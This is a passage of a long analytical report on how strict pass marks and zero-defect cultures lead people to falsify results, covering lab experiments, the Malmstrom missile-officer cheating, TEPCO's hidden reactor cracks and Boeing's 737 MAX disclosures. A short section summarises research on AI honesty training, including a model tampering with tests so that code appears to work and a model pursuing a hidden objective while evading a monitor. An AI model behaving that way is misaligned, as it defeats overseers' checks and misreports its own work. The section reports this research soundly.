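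For *The Effect of Performance Goals and Evaluation Standard on Cheating*, Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They gave a supposed aptitude test to German students, 238 in the laboratory and 253 online. They told half of them to make a very good impression and offered them up to €5 extra for performing well. They also told some participants that they would judge only the results, and others that they would judge mainly how participants reached them. The test included anagrams with no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved one was either lying or mistaken.

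In the laboratory, judging only results multiplied the odds of a false anagram claim by 1.78, but online it made no difference. For knowledge questions that students could hardly answer without looking them up, judging only results had no clear effect in the laboratory but about doubled the odds of a suspicious correct answer online. The instruction to impress had no clear effect on false anagram claims in either experiment. In the laboratory, it multiplied the odds by an estimated 1.36, but the confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 2.31, so it could have slightly discouraged lying or more than doubled the odds. Online, the instruction barely changed what participants said they were aiming for, so that experiment was a weak test of its effect.

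Much of the research on students' goals also concerns a general wish to look competent, which is different from a fixed target such as nine words. *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty*, a 2023 meta-analysis, describes earlier findings on this wish as mixed. Its own results depended partly on whether researchers had asked students about their dishonesty or measured it in some other way. One possible reason is that some students don't admit to cheating. In Fritz and colleagues' laboratory experiment, 38 percent of participants claimed to have solved an impossible anagram, but only 7 percent admitted to cheating on the test. Some of the others who claimed a solution may have made honest mistakes, but a survey that relied on admissions could miss a lot of cheating.

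A fixed target probably leads more people to make false claims when they score themselves and expect no checks. Two separate teams found gaps of about 20 percentage points, but each group had only about 50 people. That figure can't be used to estimate the effect at a missile base or an airline. The same two teams also found evidence for the near-miss effect, while Nishioka found weak evidence against it.

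### From word games to careers

In these experiments, researchers chose who had a target, which makes it easier to tell whether targets cause false reports. Outside the laboratory, ambitious people may seek out demanding jobs and also be more willing to cheat, so high standards and false reports could be linked even if the standards did not cause the reports. Random assignment largely removes this problem, though less so when each pay scheme has only one session.

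A student who admitted failure in these experiments lost at most a few dollars per round. An officer might lose her career, so she has a much stronger reason to lie. However, a false entry about a bolt could kill someone, and many people who would lie about a word game for $2 would never take that risk. Fear of punishment would also stop some people who lied in a sealed-box experiment. The experiments cannot show whether the stronger incentive to lie outweighs these deterrents.

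Research on employees gets closer to these stakes. According to the University of Georgia's *Study: High-pressure expectations lead to unethical behavior*, management researcher Marie Mitchell and her co-authors found that some employees fudge results when they feel their jobs depend on meeting high benchmarks. But researchers who study employees rarely have a secret record of the true results.

The laboratory tasks also cover only part of the problem, because they mainly measured falsification. The student participants had to report a result for every round, so they could not avoid bad news by skipping a test. A mechanic may find it easier to say nothing about a loose bolt than to write down a false measurement.

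### Training AI models to admit faults

AI developers have run related experiments on how language models report their own conduct. These experiments do not test whether a company will report a model's faults to the public or a regulator.

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, uses a grader to score a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a single score covers both the answer and the model's account of how it got there, admitting a fault can lower the score, so training may teach the model to hide its faults.

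OpenAI tried to remove this penalty in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After answering, the model is asked for a confession, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this does not affect the answer's score. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program but tampers with the tests so that the program appears to work, and the grader gives the answer one point. Under a single score, the model could lose that point by admitting the tampering. With separate scores, it keeps the point either way and earns another for an honest confession. In terms of the mechanic's decision, L is zero. Protected reporting in aviation rests on a similar idea, though it only limits the penalty.

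OpenAI found that the model often confessed when its answer had concealed a fault, but that training made its confessions only modestly more honest. The method does not discourage the tampering, which still earns its point, just as a lenient penalty gives the mechanic less reason to tighten the bolt properly. It also needs a grader that can recognise a false confession, because a denial may score as well as the truth if the grader misses the tampering. Nor can a model confess to an error it has no way of recognising, such as a wrong date that it learned as fact.

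*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a different method, which trains a model on examples of admissions instead of rewarding them separately. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make occasional mistakes on factual questions and to admit them when asked. They then gave it tasks in which it had to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's request without a monitor catching it. When they questioned it afterwards, the model tended to reveal the details of the objective, even under pressure to conceal it.

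The training had covered only simple factual mistakes, yet the model was also honest about a quite different kind of concealment. But in both experiments the model was asked directly to account for itself, whereas the mechanic with a loose bolt usually has to raise the subject himself.

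## Investigations of cheating on military nuclear tests

From November 2011 to November 2013, dozens of nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared answers to their monthly tests or knew about the sharing and didn't report it. Launch officers there had far more to lose from a poor result than the students in the word-game experiments did.

### How a pass mark of 90 became 100

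Malmstrom's 341st Missile Wing is responsible for 150 Minuteman III missiles. At the time, about 200 launch officers, most of them in their twenties, staffed its underground control centres in pairs. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, described their tests at a briefing on 27 March 2014 (Defense Department, 2014). Each officer took three tests a month, of about 30 questions each. The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could get three questions wrong and still pass.

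Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said at the same briefing that test scores had sometimes been the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who were not. The effective pass mark was therefore close to 100. In NPR's *To stop cheating nuclear officers ditch the grades* (2014), Lieutenant Daniel Sharp of F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming recalled hearing that a score of 90 made him "a D student".

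An officer who answers 99 percent of questions correctly would have a better than 99 percent chance of passing every test for a year, but only a 40 percent chance of three perfect scores in a month. Her chance of 36 perfect scores in a year would be about 1 in 50,000. When she fell short of 100, she would get only one question wrong 86 percent of the time. In the laboratory, people were most tempted to lie when they had just missed a target.

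Promotion to instructor also cut officers' shifts in the underground centres from eight a month to two, according to the Department of Defense's (2014) Independent Review of its nuclear forces, led by retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey. The review concluded that crews tried to excel at their duties partly to spend less time underground.

### What the investigators found

Air Force agents discovered the cheating while investigating drug use, when they searched the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom and found test material. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that investigators used the nickname "librarians" for four junior officers at the center of the exchanges. The four allegedly sent answers by text message, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer. Wilson said that three of them were also under investigation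 for illegal drug activity.

Wilson assigned Lieutenant General Holmes, the vice commander of the Air Force's training command, to lead a Commander Directed Investigation into the cheating and its causes. The number of officers involved changed several times:

| Date | Officers or cases | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2014 | 34 | Officers in the first announcement, when officials dated the cheating to August and September 2013 |
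| Later in January | 92 | Officers under investigation for cheating or for knowing about it |
| Holmes's report, February | 98 | 79 cases substantiated, 9 unsubstantiated, 10 kept by the Air Force's special investigators |
| 27 March 2014 | 100 | 9 officers cleared, 9 still with the special investigators, 82 facing discipline |

The first figure comes from Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*. Holmes's team reviewed 88 of the 98 cases, because the other ten involved classified material. After he finished, the total rose by two and the number handled by special investigators fell by one. The three cases this added to the 88 would explain why 82 officers faced discipline in March when Holmes had substantiated 79 cases.

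The 79 include officers who knew about the sharing and did not report it, and none of these figures is a count of people who cheated. Wilson said some of those involved took part once and others many times. Even so, 79 is about 40 percent of the wing's launch officers. James said events could have gone very differently if one person had spoken up. The officers who knew concealed their colleagues' misconduct for two years, probably in part out of loyalty as well as fear for their careers.

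A year later, 16 officers had received punishments that included a reprimand and loss of pay (Lowther, 2015, *A year later*), and most of the others had received milder administrative action. The Air Force also removed nine commanders and other leaders at Malmstrom, and the wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned.

### Whether anyone cheated in order to pass

Wilson said that none of the officers had needed the leaked material to pass. Lowther, who served on Holmes's team, also wrote that none had cheated to pass. He wrote that they wanted scores of 100 to improve their prospects and avoid punishment in a force that always expected perfection.

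A retest provides some support for this. In January 2014 the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Cecil Haney, ordered the whole missile force to retake the proficiency exam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, 95.6 percent of the 472 officers who took it passed, and a Pentagon spokesman said this was in line with past results. If many of these officers had been relying on leaked answers to reach 90 percent, and cheating was harder on the retest, the pass rate should have fallen.

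The suspended officers did not take the retest, so its results are not direct evidence about them. The pass rate also does not show whether other officers had been cheating to get perfect scores, because an officer who could score 95 without cheating but had been copying answers to get 100 would have passed both times. The share of officers who scored exactly 100 before and after the scandal would have been much more informative.

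The retest also casts some doubt on the claim that nobody cheated to pass. Twenty-one officers, or 4.4 percent, failed it. If the 79 officers in Holmes's report were typical, three or four of them would have failed any given test without help. At three tests a month, an average officer would have failed about three times in two years. Failures may have been concentrated among a few weak officers, but someone who receives the answers beforehand cannot know whether he would have passed without them. Some of the leaked answers probably turned a fail into a pass, even if most of the officers were trying to get 100.

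Former officers also described helping others pass. Edward Warren, who served at F.E. Warren from 2009 to 2013, said in NPR's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014) that he had made sure junior officers did not fail and had received similar help himself. Another former missile officer, Brian Weeden, told NPR (2014) that he used to look over new deputies' tests before they handed them in and tell them which answers to reconsider. He thought the damage an early bad score would do to their careers far outweighed any ethical violation. People who see cheating as kindness to a colleague won't feel much of the reluctance to deceive represented by H in the formal model.

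The false scores also hid gaps in crews' knowledge. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept people from identifying their weaknesses and working on them. The gaps may not have been large, since Warren, Weeden and others told NPR that most officers knew their jobs and performed correctly in monthly simulator sessions, where instructors watched them and they could not cheat. This evidence comes from former officers' recollections, not from simulator records.

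### Why the Air Force stopped recording scores

Jacobson (2014) also reports in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal* that the Air Force kept the pass mark at 90 percent but began to record only whether an officer had passed. This reduced the pressure to score 100, because nobody choosing officers for promotion could tell a 93 from a 100. In the earlier example of twenty officers competing for ten promotions, the board would see twenty passes and could no longer rule out the six who scored below 100, so the effective pass mark would fall back to 90.

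An officer who expects to score 88 has as much reason to cheat as before. About one in 23 officers who took the retest failed, so this group is small on any one test, but failing could still have serious consequences for them. Without scores, the Air Force also can no longer look for an implausible number of perfect records, which is one of the few ways to detect cheating from the results alone.

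Officers also still competed for the same jobs. Lieutenant Colonel Barry Little, who headed training at F.E. Warren, told NPR that performance in the launch simulator would now count for more in promotions, as would an officer's reputation among his peers. A simulator session in front of an instructor is much harder to falsify than a written test. But if promotions depend on it, crews have less freedom to make mistakes there and learn from them. Wilson said that simulator training had already become a series of evaluations before the scandal.

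Lowther reports that by early 2015 the Air Force had replaced the monthly written tests with an extra monthly simulator session, a non-jeopardy assessment in which crews could practise their weak points without fear of disqualification for a mistake. Wilson had also announced plans to evaluate crews every 17 months, as the Air Force does with aircrews, using written tests, a simulated emergency and observation of a real shift.

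There is little evidence that these reforms lasted or reduced cheating. Lowther returned to all three missile bases after a year, interviewed more than 50 people and found dramatic change. However, he worked for an Air Force research institute and was judging reforms that followed partly from his own team's investigation. The Air Force had also shifted $160 million to the missile force and was adding staff, so any improvement in honesty would be hard to attribute to the new testing rules.

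The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined how the Pentagon was following up two 2014 reviews of its nuclear forces, including the one by Welch and Harvey. GAO's *Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Reviews*, published in July 2016, reports that the Pentagon had divided the reviews' recommendations, and a few from Strategic Command, into 247 items. By April 2016 the Pentagon had closed 20, while 28 were awaiting a decision on closure and 199 were in progress. Officials expected to need about 15 years to carry out most of the recommendations and measure their effects. GAO judged the Pentagon's process for tracking the items generally sound but did not examine whether officers had stopped cheating.

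### The Navy's case at Charleston

About three weeks after the first Malmstrom announcement, the Navy disclosed a cheating case of its own. Air Force Magazine (2014) reports that about 30 sailors qualified to stand watch over a reactor allegedly cheated on a written exam at the Navy's Nuclear Power Training Unit in Charleston, South Carolina.

The Department of Defense's Independent Review compared the two cases and found similar pressures. At both bases, people's careers had come to depend on tests meant to measure whether they could do a task. The Charleston exam was part of an advanced qualification that sailors in the nuclear forces needed to become chief petty officers. Many had asked to work at Charleston mainly to earn this qualification, and some had bought homes there. They routinely worked 12-hour days and then studied for the exam.

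At Malmstrom, the career benefit came largely from scoring above the pass mark, so hiding the scores could remove it. At Charleston, much depended on qualifying at all, so sailors would still have needed to pass even if nobody recorded their scores. Reducing the pressure there would probably require giving sailors more chances to qualify or another route to promotion.

Sailors elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force also told the reviewers that if too many people passed a written test, outside organisations would conclude that it was too easy. Examiners therefore added obscure questions to keep the average grade and the failure rate where they wanted them. The reviewers found similar practices in the Air Force. Making the test harder is a poor response to very high scores, even though such scores may well deserve suspicion, as the calculation about perfect records showed. It does nothing for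 sailors who have studied honestly, and it gives those who can obtain the answers even more reason to use them.

### Micro-perfection and inspections

Welch and Harvey's team used the term "micro-perfection" for the demand that people make no mistakes in any operational or administrative task. The reviewers accepted that nuclear work needs a very high standard, but objected that leaders treated trivial errors like serious ones, mainly to reduce the risk of outside criticism. Commanders then added so many checks and procedures that the overall risk to the mission increased.

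The same thinking affected inspections of whole units. One person's mistake and one inspector's judgement could fail an entire missile wing or submarine, even if the mistake was not critical. Most units passed, so inspectors evidently did not fail a unit for every mistake, but a commander could not be sure which mistakes would count. The missile wing at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota went through 32 inspections or similar exercises in 2013, which took more than 100 days.

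Passing an inspection did not necessarily protect launch officers at Minot. Air Force Magazine reports that the Air Force took 17 of them off duty in 2013 after a poor but passing grade in missile operations. The grade may not have been the only reason, since an officer commanding the crews also complained by email of "rot" and deliberate rule-breaking, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*.

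The Independent Review gives an example, unrelated to exams, of people avoiding checks that might reveal a problem. A screening programme required people who worked with nuclear weapons to be mentally and physically fit for duty. Many units suspended people from these duties for any off-base medical or dental appointment until a medical officer cleared them, so some especially conscientious people skipped examinations and treatment they needed because they did not want to let their teams down. Common sense suggested that most of their conditions would not affect their reliability, but a person who avoids doctors may also fail to discover a condition that would affect it.

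Commanders were also typically reluctant to lower their unit's readiness rating to report a staff shortage. A unit could fill nearly all its posts while many of its people were still apprentices, and headquarters would see it as fully staffed unless the commander lowered the rating. The reviewers recommended that the Navy and Air Force report the number of qualified people separately.

These findings come from visits to 13 Navy and Air Force nuclear sites and from what people there told the reviewers. The reviewers wrote that they were as interested in perceptions as in facts, because beliefs drive behaviour. The findings are good evidence that people in several parts of the nuclear force felt punished for small errors, but they don't measure how many errors went unreported.

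### Who was to blame

Stanley blamed the officers in his resignation letter, which Burns quotes, writing of the "extraordinarily selfish actions" of people entrusted with the country's most powerful weapons. Wilson partly agreed, telling reporters that the cheating probably would not have happened without the officers at the centre of the ring who were also suspected of drug offences. One reporter suggested that talk of a perfection culture sounded like an excuse.

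Holmes put more of the blame on leaders. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he called the "zero defect" culture that senior leaders had ordered "unrealistic and unobtainable" in his report, and concluded that it had worsened morale and encouraged dishonesty. He also found that leaders had sent mixed messages by pressing young officers for high scores while tacitly condoning ways of helping those who might fall short, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

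How much local commanders knew remains disputed. The Associated Press reports that investigators found no commander who knew about the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom. Yet 60.2 percent of the missile officers who responded to Holmes's survey agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders were aware of improper behaviour, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer. The officers had a motive to spread the blame to their leaders, and commanders had a motive to deny knowledge. Both findings could still be true, because "improper behaviour" covers much more than texting answers.

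Individual dishonesty and institutional pressure each explain part of the cheating. All of Malmstrom's launch officers were under pressure to get perfect scores, but about half were never implicated, so pressure alone does not explain who cheated. But four dishonest officers could not have run a ring without dozens of others who wanted the answers or were willing to keep quiet. About three quarters of those accused were lieutenants. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer quoted by the Associated Press, argued that such junior people had more likely adopted existing standards than invented the practice.

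The demand for perfection was only one of several problems in the missile force. Lowther describes officers who thought their mission had lost its importance after the Cold War, worked in neglected facilities and had too few experienced people to guide them. He argues that officers who felt stuck in a dead-end field made more mistakes and broke more rules. Mobile phones also made it easy to send answers to many people at once. The case therefore cannot show how much cheating the same tests would have led to at a well-funded base with high morale.

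The scope of each investigation affected its conclusions. Holmes had orders to examine the testing culture and the leadership as well as the accused officers, and he found faults in both the culture and the leadership. The Independent Review notes that the Navy's investigators at Charleston concentrated on the facts about the accused and did not try to determine whether wider problems contributed. Their findings therefore include no institutional causes, but this is not evidence that there were none at Charleston.

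The Air Force's treatment of commanders could also discourage reporting. Wilson said the nine commanders had failed to supervise their crews and should have known about the cheating. Other commanders could decide to look harder for cheating, but only if they believed they would keep their jobs if they found and reported a ring. Otherwise, finding one would threaten their careers.

### Whether the cheating went beyond Malmstrom

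Officials said they had found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases, F.E. Warren and Minot. Holmes's team visited both, interviewed leaders and held focus groups. Wilson had also asked every missile crew member whether they knew of any compromised tests, and nobody outside Malmstrom reported any. When reporters asked whether investigators had examined phones elsewhere, Wilson replied that they had followed the evidence and it had not led to another base.

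That is weak evidence of honesty, because admitting such knowledge could have ended an officer's career. In the earlier model, L was very high and, without phone searches, p was low. A self-interested officer who had cheated would therefore have given the same answer as one who had not. At Malmstrom itself, direct questions had not uncovered the cheating ring.

NPR reached eight former missile officers who had served over several decades, and seven admitted to some kind of cheating. Warren described senior officers at his base checking junior colleagues' answers and pointing out which ones to recheck. Former officers have much less to lose by telling the truth than serving ones. However, these eight are not a representative sample, so their accounts can show that cheating occurred elsewhere but not how common it was.

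Holmes's own report also contains signs that the cheating extended beyond Malmstrom. Holmes found that instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where all new missile officers trained, had "conditioned" students to expect help on tests at their future bases. These students went on to all three missile bases, and it seems unlikely that only those sent to Malmstrom received the help they expected.

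Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as cheating. Wilson was talking about a ring that texted answers, which may have existed at only one base. Warren and Weeden described a quiet hint to a colleague in the same room, which Weeden did not consider cheating. Hinting could have been common across the force even if texting answers was not.

Officials found cheating at the base where agents had searched phones for a different reason. Investigators usually begin where someone has already found a problem, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how often zero-defect standards lead to cheating. Outside reviews can also miss cheating. According to PBS NewsHour's *Cheating nuclear force rated thoroughly professional 2013* (2014), a Pentagon advisory group, also led by Welch, gave the missile force an assessment in April 2013 that Air Force leaders found encouraging. By then, officers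 at Malmstrom had been sharing answers for more than a year.

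## Investigations of companies that hid defects from safety regulators

Companies that run reactors or build aircraft often choose their own tests, carry them out and write the report for the regulator, much as AI developers test their own models. This gives the companies more ways to avoid a bad result than the missile officers at Malmstrom had, because the officers took exams written by other people. A bad result can also cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

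### Tokyo Electric's cracked reactors

On 29 August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, announced that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest electric utility, had falsified records of its own inspections and hidden this for years. TEPCO admitted it later that day. *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, written by critics of nuclear power in Nuke Info Tokyo, reports that the company had tried to hide cracks in 13 of its 17 reactors. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems gave a narrower count of 29 suspect repair records at eight reactors. Most of these records concerned the core shroud, a stainless steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel and guides the flow of cooling water.

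According to TEPCO's own list of cases, staff found cracks in one shroud during a voluntary inspection in 1994 and left them out of the Japanese-language report. In another case, signs of cracks appeared in the English version of a report but not in the Japanese one, which makes an honest oversight unlikely. In 1997 the company did report some cracks to the ministry that then regulated nuclear power, but it gave a false date for their discovery. The true date would presumably have revealed that it had kept quiet about them. The simple model of the mechanic leaves out this problem. Once he has hidden an error, he loses more than L by reporting it a year later, because the report also exposes the delay.

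One entry even concerns a bolt that was not fully tightened, which workers found in 1992 while replacing access hole covers at a reactor. TEPCO concluded that the other bolts held the cover firmly enough, and the ministry completed its inspection.

The regulator could have acted much sooner. Modern Power Systems reports that a whistleblower who worked for a TEPCO contractor had told the ministry about the irregularities in mid-2000. TEPCO's timeline of one case, involving a reactor's steam dryer, shows how slowly the inquiry went. The regulator had asked about reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, but the incident had happened at reactor 3, and General Electric, the contractor, confirmed this only in May 2002. It also said it could not ask the person who had led the dryer work, because he had left the company. The safety authorities conceded that they had reacted too slowly, according to The Christian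 Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*.

TEPCO's senior executives announced their resignations within days. The Deccan Herald reports that regulators made the company suspend all 17 of its reactors in 2003. Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* describes a critical shortage of electricity in TEPCO's area that summer, and notes that the regulator saw no safety problem in the reactors. The false entries dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and inspectors had since rechecked the same places, because each reactor has a periodic inspection every 13 months. If the cracks were harmless, TEPCO's reason for hiding them is less obvious.

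### Whether the rules demanded a reactor without cracks

TEPCO hid cracks partly because Japan had no accepted way to show that a crack was harmless. Engineers checked working parts against standards for designing and making new ones, and generally had to repair or replace a cracked part. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Govt Agency Proposes “Defects Standards” and Citizens Against the Plan* complains that the proposed standards would let reactors keep running with cracks that previously required a shutdown for repairs. The article was meant to make the new standards look lax, so it may exaggerate how strict the old practice was, but it was not written to excuse TEPCO.

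In practice, the pass mark was close to zero cracks of any size. Reporting a crack could mean a shutdown as well as a repair, so L was large. The chance of detection was low because TEPCO's own staff and contractors carried out the inspections. However, known cracks did not always stop a reactor. After the whistleblower's report, regulators told TEPCO to investigate and let the reactors run, according to the Deccan Herald. An engineer who found a crack could hope for similar leniency, but no published rule guaranteed it.

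*Implementation of Regulatory Rules on Fitness-for-Service for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* describes the rules that took effect on 1 October 2003, under which codes from the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers are used to decide whether a cracked part is still fit for service. At first the rules covered only core shrouds and class 1 components, which include the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's pressurised water. Other parts were to be added as the codes developed and the industry set up a system for proving that its inspection methods worked.

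In simplified form, a fitness-for-service assessment estimates how long a cracked part can safely stay in use. Suppose a shroud wall is 50 mm thick and needs 25 mm of sound metal to withstand an earthquake with a safety margin. An inspector measures a crack 10 mm deep, which engineers expect to grow by at most 3 mm a year. After five years it would be at most 25 mm deep, leaving the required 25 mm of sound metal, so the operator can wait up to five years before repairing it. A crack 19 mm deep would allow only two years, and one 30 mm deep would need repair immediately. The new rule therefore bases the repair deadline on the crack's depth and expected growth, whereas the old practice would have required repairs in all three cases.

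The regulator reached this kind of conclusion about a real shroud before the new rules took effect. The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003) reports that the regulator judged the cracked shroud at Onagawa 1, another utility's reactor, would pose no hazard for five years even if the cracks kept growing. Engineers evidently knew how to make such an assessment, but the rules had not allowed them to rely on the result.

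Graded rules depend on accurate measurement, though. The agency admitted that it had seen streaky patterns during inspections in 2001 and had not recognised them as cracks. In the example, if the crack is really 15 mm deep, the wall becomes too thin after just over three years. The operator can still gain by understating the depth, since every 3 mm he takes off the reading allows another year of operation, but he has much less reason to hide a shallow crack entirely.

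### Whether the reform made Japanese utilities more honest

In January 2007, TEPCO admitted to many more falsifications. It had falsified technical data nearly 200 times at three nuclear plants to pass compulsory government inspections more easily, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. These cases ran from 1977 to 2002, so they are not evidence that the new rules failed.

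The list stops just before the reform, which is mildly encouraging. But TEPCO compiled the list itself, and the scandal had given it other reasons to behave better after 2002, including the loss of its senior executives and a long shutdown. A more convincing test would compare the cracks that utilities reported before and after 2003 with the cracks that independent inspectors found in the same reactors.

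In the most serious later case, Chubu Electric announced in January 2026 that there had been misconduct over earthquake data for its Hamaoka nuclear plant. Adnkronos' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* reports that the company is suspected of underestimating how strongly the ground could shake, using a different method from the one it had explained to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the current regulator. Chubu had also confirmed incomplete reporting during the 2002 scandal, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*.

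The fitness-for-service rules cover cracks, not earthquake estimates, so they could hardly have prevented the Hamaoka case. The case suggests that a better rule for one kind of defect will not make a company honest about others. The authority now expects to seek criminal penalties for false statements in safety applications, which would raise F in the formal model. It learned of the Hamaoka case from an external tip-off, as its predecessor had learned about TEPCO from a whistleblower. A higher F will have little effect if the regulator still depends on such tips and they remain rare.

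### Boeing and the cost of simulator training

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of the older 737 NG. Its larger engines were mounted further forward and higher, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. The original version of MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

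*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces many of Boeing's decisions to its wish to avoid a requirement that pilots train in a flight simulator. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need when they move between models. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which pilots can complete on a computer, because anything above that could require simulator time.

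In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training, or more than 10 hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also cover Southwest's training expenses beyond 10 hours. The committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract.

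That estimate is probably too high. It seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest only had an option to buy; without them, the figure would be about $280 million. It also assumes that pilots could not have flown both models interchangeably after completing the simulator training. But simulator training would have caused problems beyond the Southwest contract, because simulators were scarce. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots. Training them all would have taken 420 days if two pilots shared each four-hour session and the simulator ran 20 hours a day. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned colleagues in 2015 that training above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers.

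### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, as the committee accepts. Boeing's lawyers wrote in 2020 that employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators as new. The dispute is over how much Boeing emphasized MCAS and how much detail it gave. According to an internal email from June 2013, employees worried that stressing MCAS as "a new function" might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it as an extension of an existing system. An international review by aviation authorities found that separate FAA groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, so none could easily see what it meant for safety.

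The more serious omission concerned a March 2016 redesign in which Boeing gave MCAS much greater power over the aircraft. The FAA group that set training requirements did not learn of this change until after the Lion Air crash. In 2015, the group had listed six systems that might require simulator training, but MCAS was not among them. In August 2016, the group provisionally approved Level B training, and the FAA later estimated that the resulting course took about two hours.

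Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and react to this type of fault in four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing changed neither the design nor the pilot training in response.

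Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee's concession that Boeing "was not required to share this information", although the committee called the silence inexcusable. One pilot's slow response in the simulator does not show how often others would react too slowly, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. The committee found that Boeing simply assumed they would respond quickly. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, told the committee that he had always known this type of fault could be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. His statement does not address whether they would intervene in time, which was the question the simulator session had raised.

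The training threshold also affected the aircraft's design. The committee found that Boeing had left out some safety features, such as a backup method of calculating airspeed, partly because they might lead to simulator training. An honest report to the FAA could not have corrected this effect on the design. Teal and another senior manager argued that the goal was safety, since a pilot who flies both models on the same day is less likely to make mistakes if they handle alike. That is a reasonable argument for making the models similar, but not for withholding information about the remaining differences. Forkner boasted that talking airlines out of simulator training had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". In January 2020, with the aircraft grounded, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

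### The legal outcome

In January 2021 the Justice Department brought a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States against Boeing. Under an agreement with the company, prosecutors would not pursue the charge as long as Boeing paid a settlement and did more to obey the laws against fraud. In that agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. The committee also blamed managers, engineers and the FAA, but its conclusions are not court findings. No court has tried Boeing on the criminal charge. Prosecutors charged Forkner separately, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

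Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The Justice Department negotiated a new deal in 2025 that required no guilty plea. The deal committed Boeing to a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for its compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a* that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit Boeing.

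O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed to hold Boeing accountable. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused in May to rehear the case. The appeal depended on the rights of the victims' families, not on whether Boeing had deceived anyone.

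Judge O'Connor did find that an honest account to the FAA would have led to pilot training that prevented the crashes, and he therefore treated the 346 dead as crime victims. This is according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), written by the families' lawyer. The judge made the finding in a dispute over the families' rights, so it carries less weight than a verdict after a full trial. Civil cases continue, and a federal jury recently awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

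### How far the thresholds explain the concealment

Investigators at Daihatsu, a car maker owned by Toyota, blamed an expectation of flawless results. An outside committee reported in December 2023 that staff had rigged safety tests for decades. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) lists 174 new irregularities, affecting 64 models and three engines. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, described intense pressure to pass crash tests at the first attempt so that the company would destroy fewer cars, and a mindset that "no failure can be forgiven", according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. Because managers applied this zero-defect standard to save money, its effect is hard to separate from that of cost. The committee also blamed tight and rigid schedules. CarSifu's *Toyota vows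 reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* reports that the irregularities went back to 1989 but began to increase in 2014. A long-standing intolerance of failure would not by itself explain that increase.

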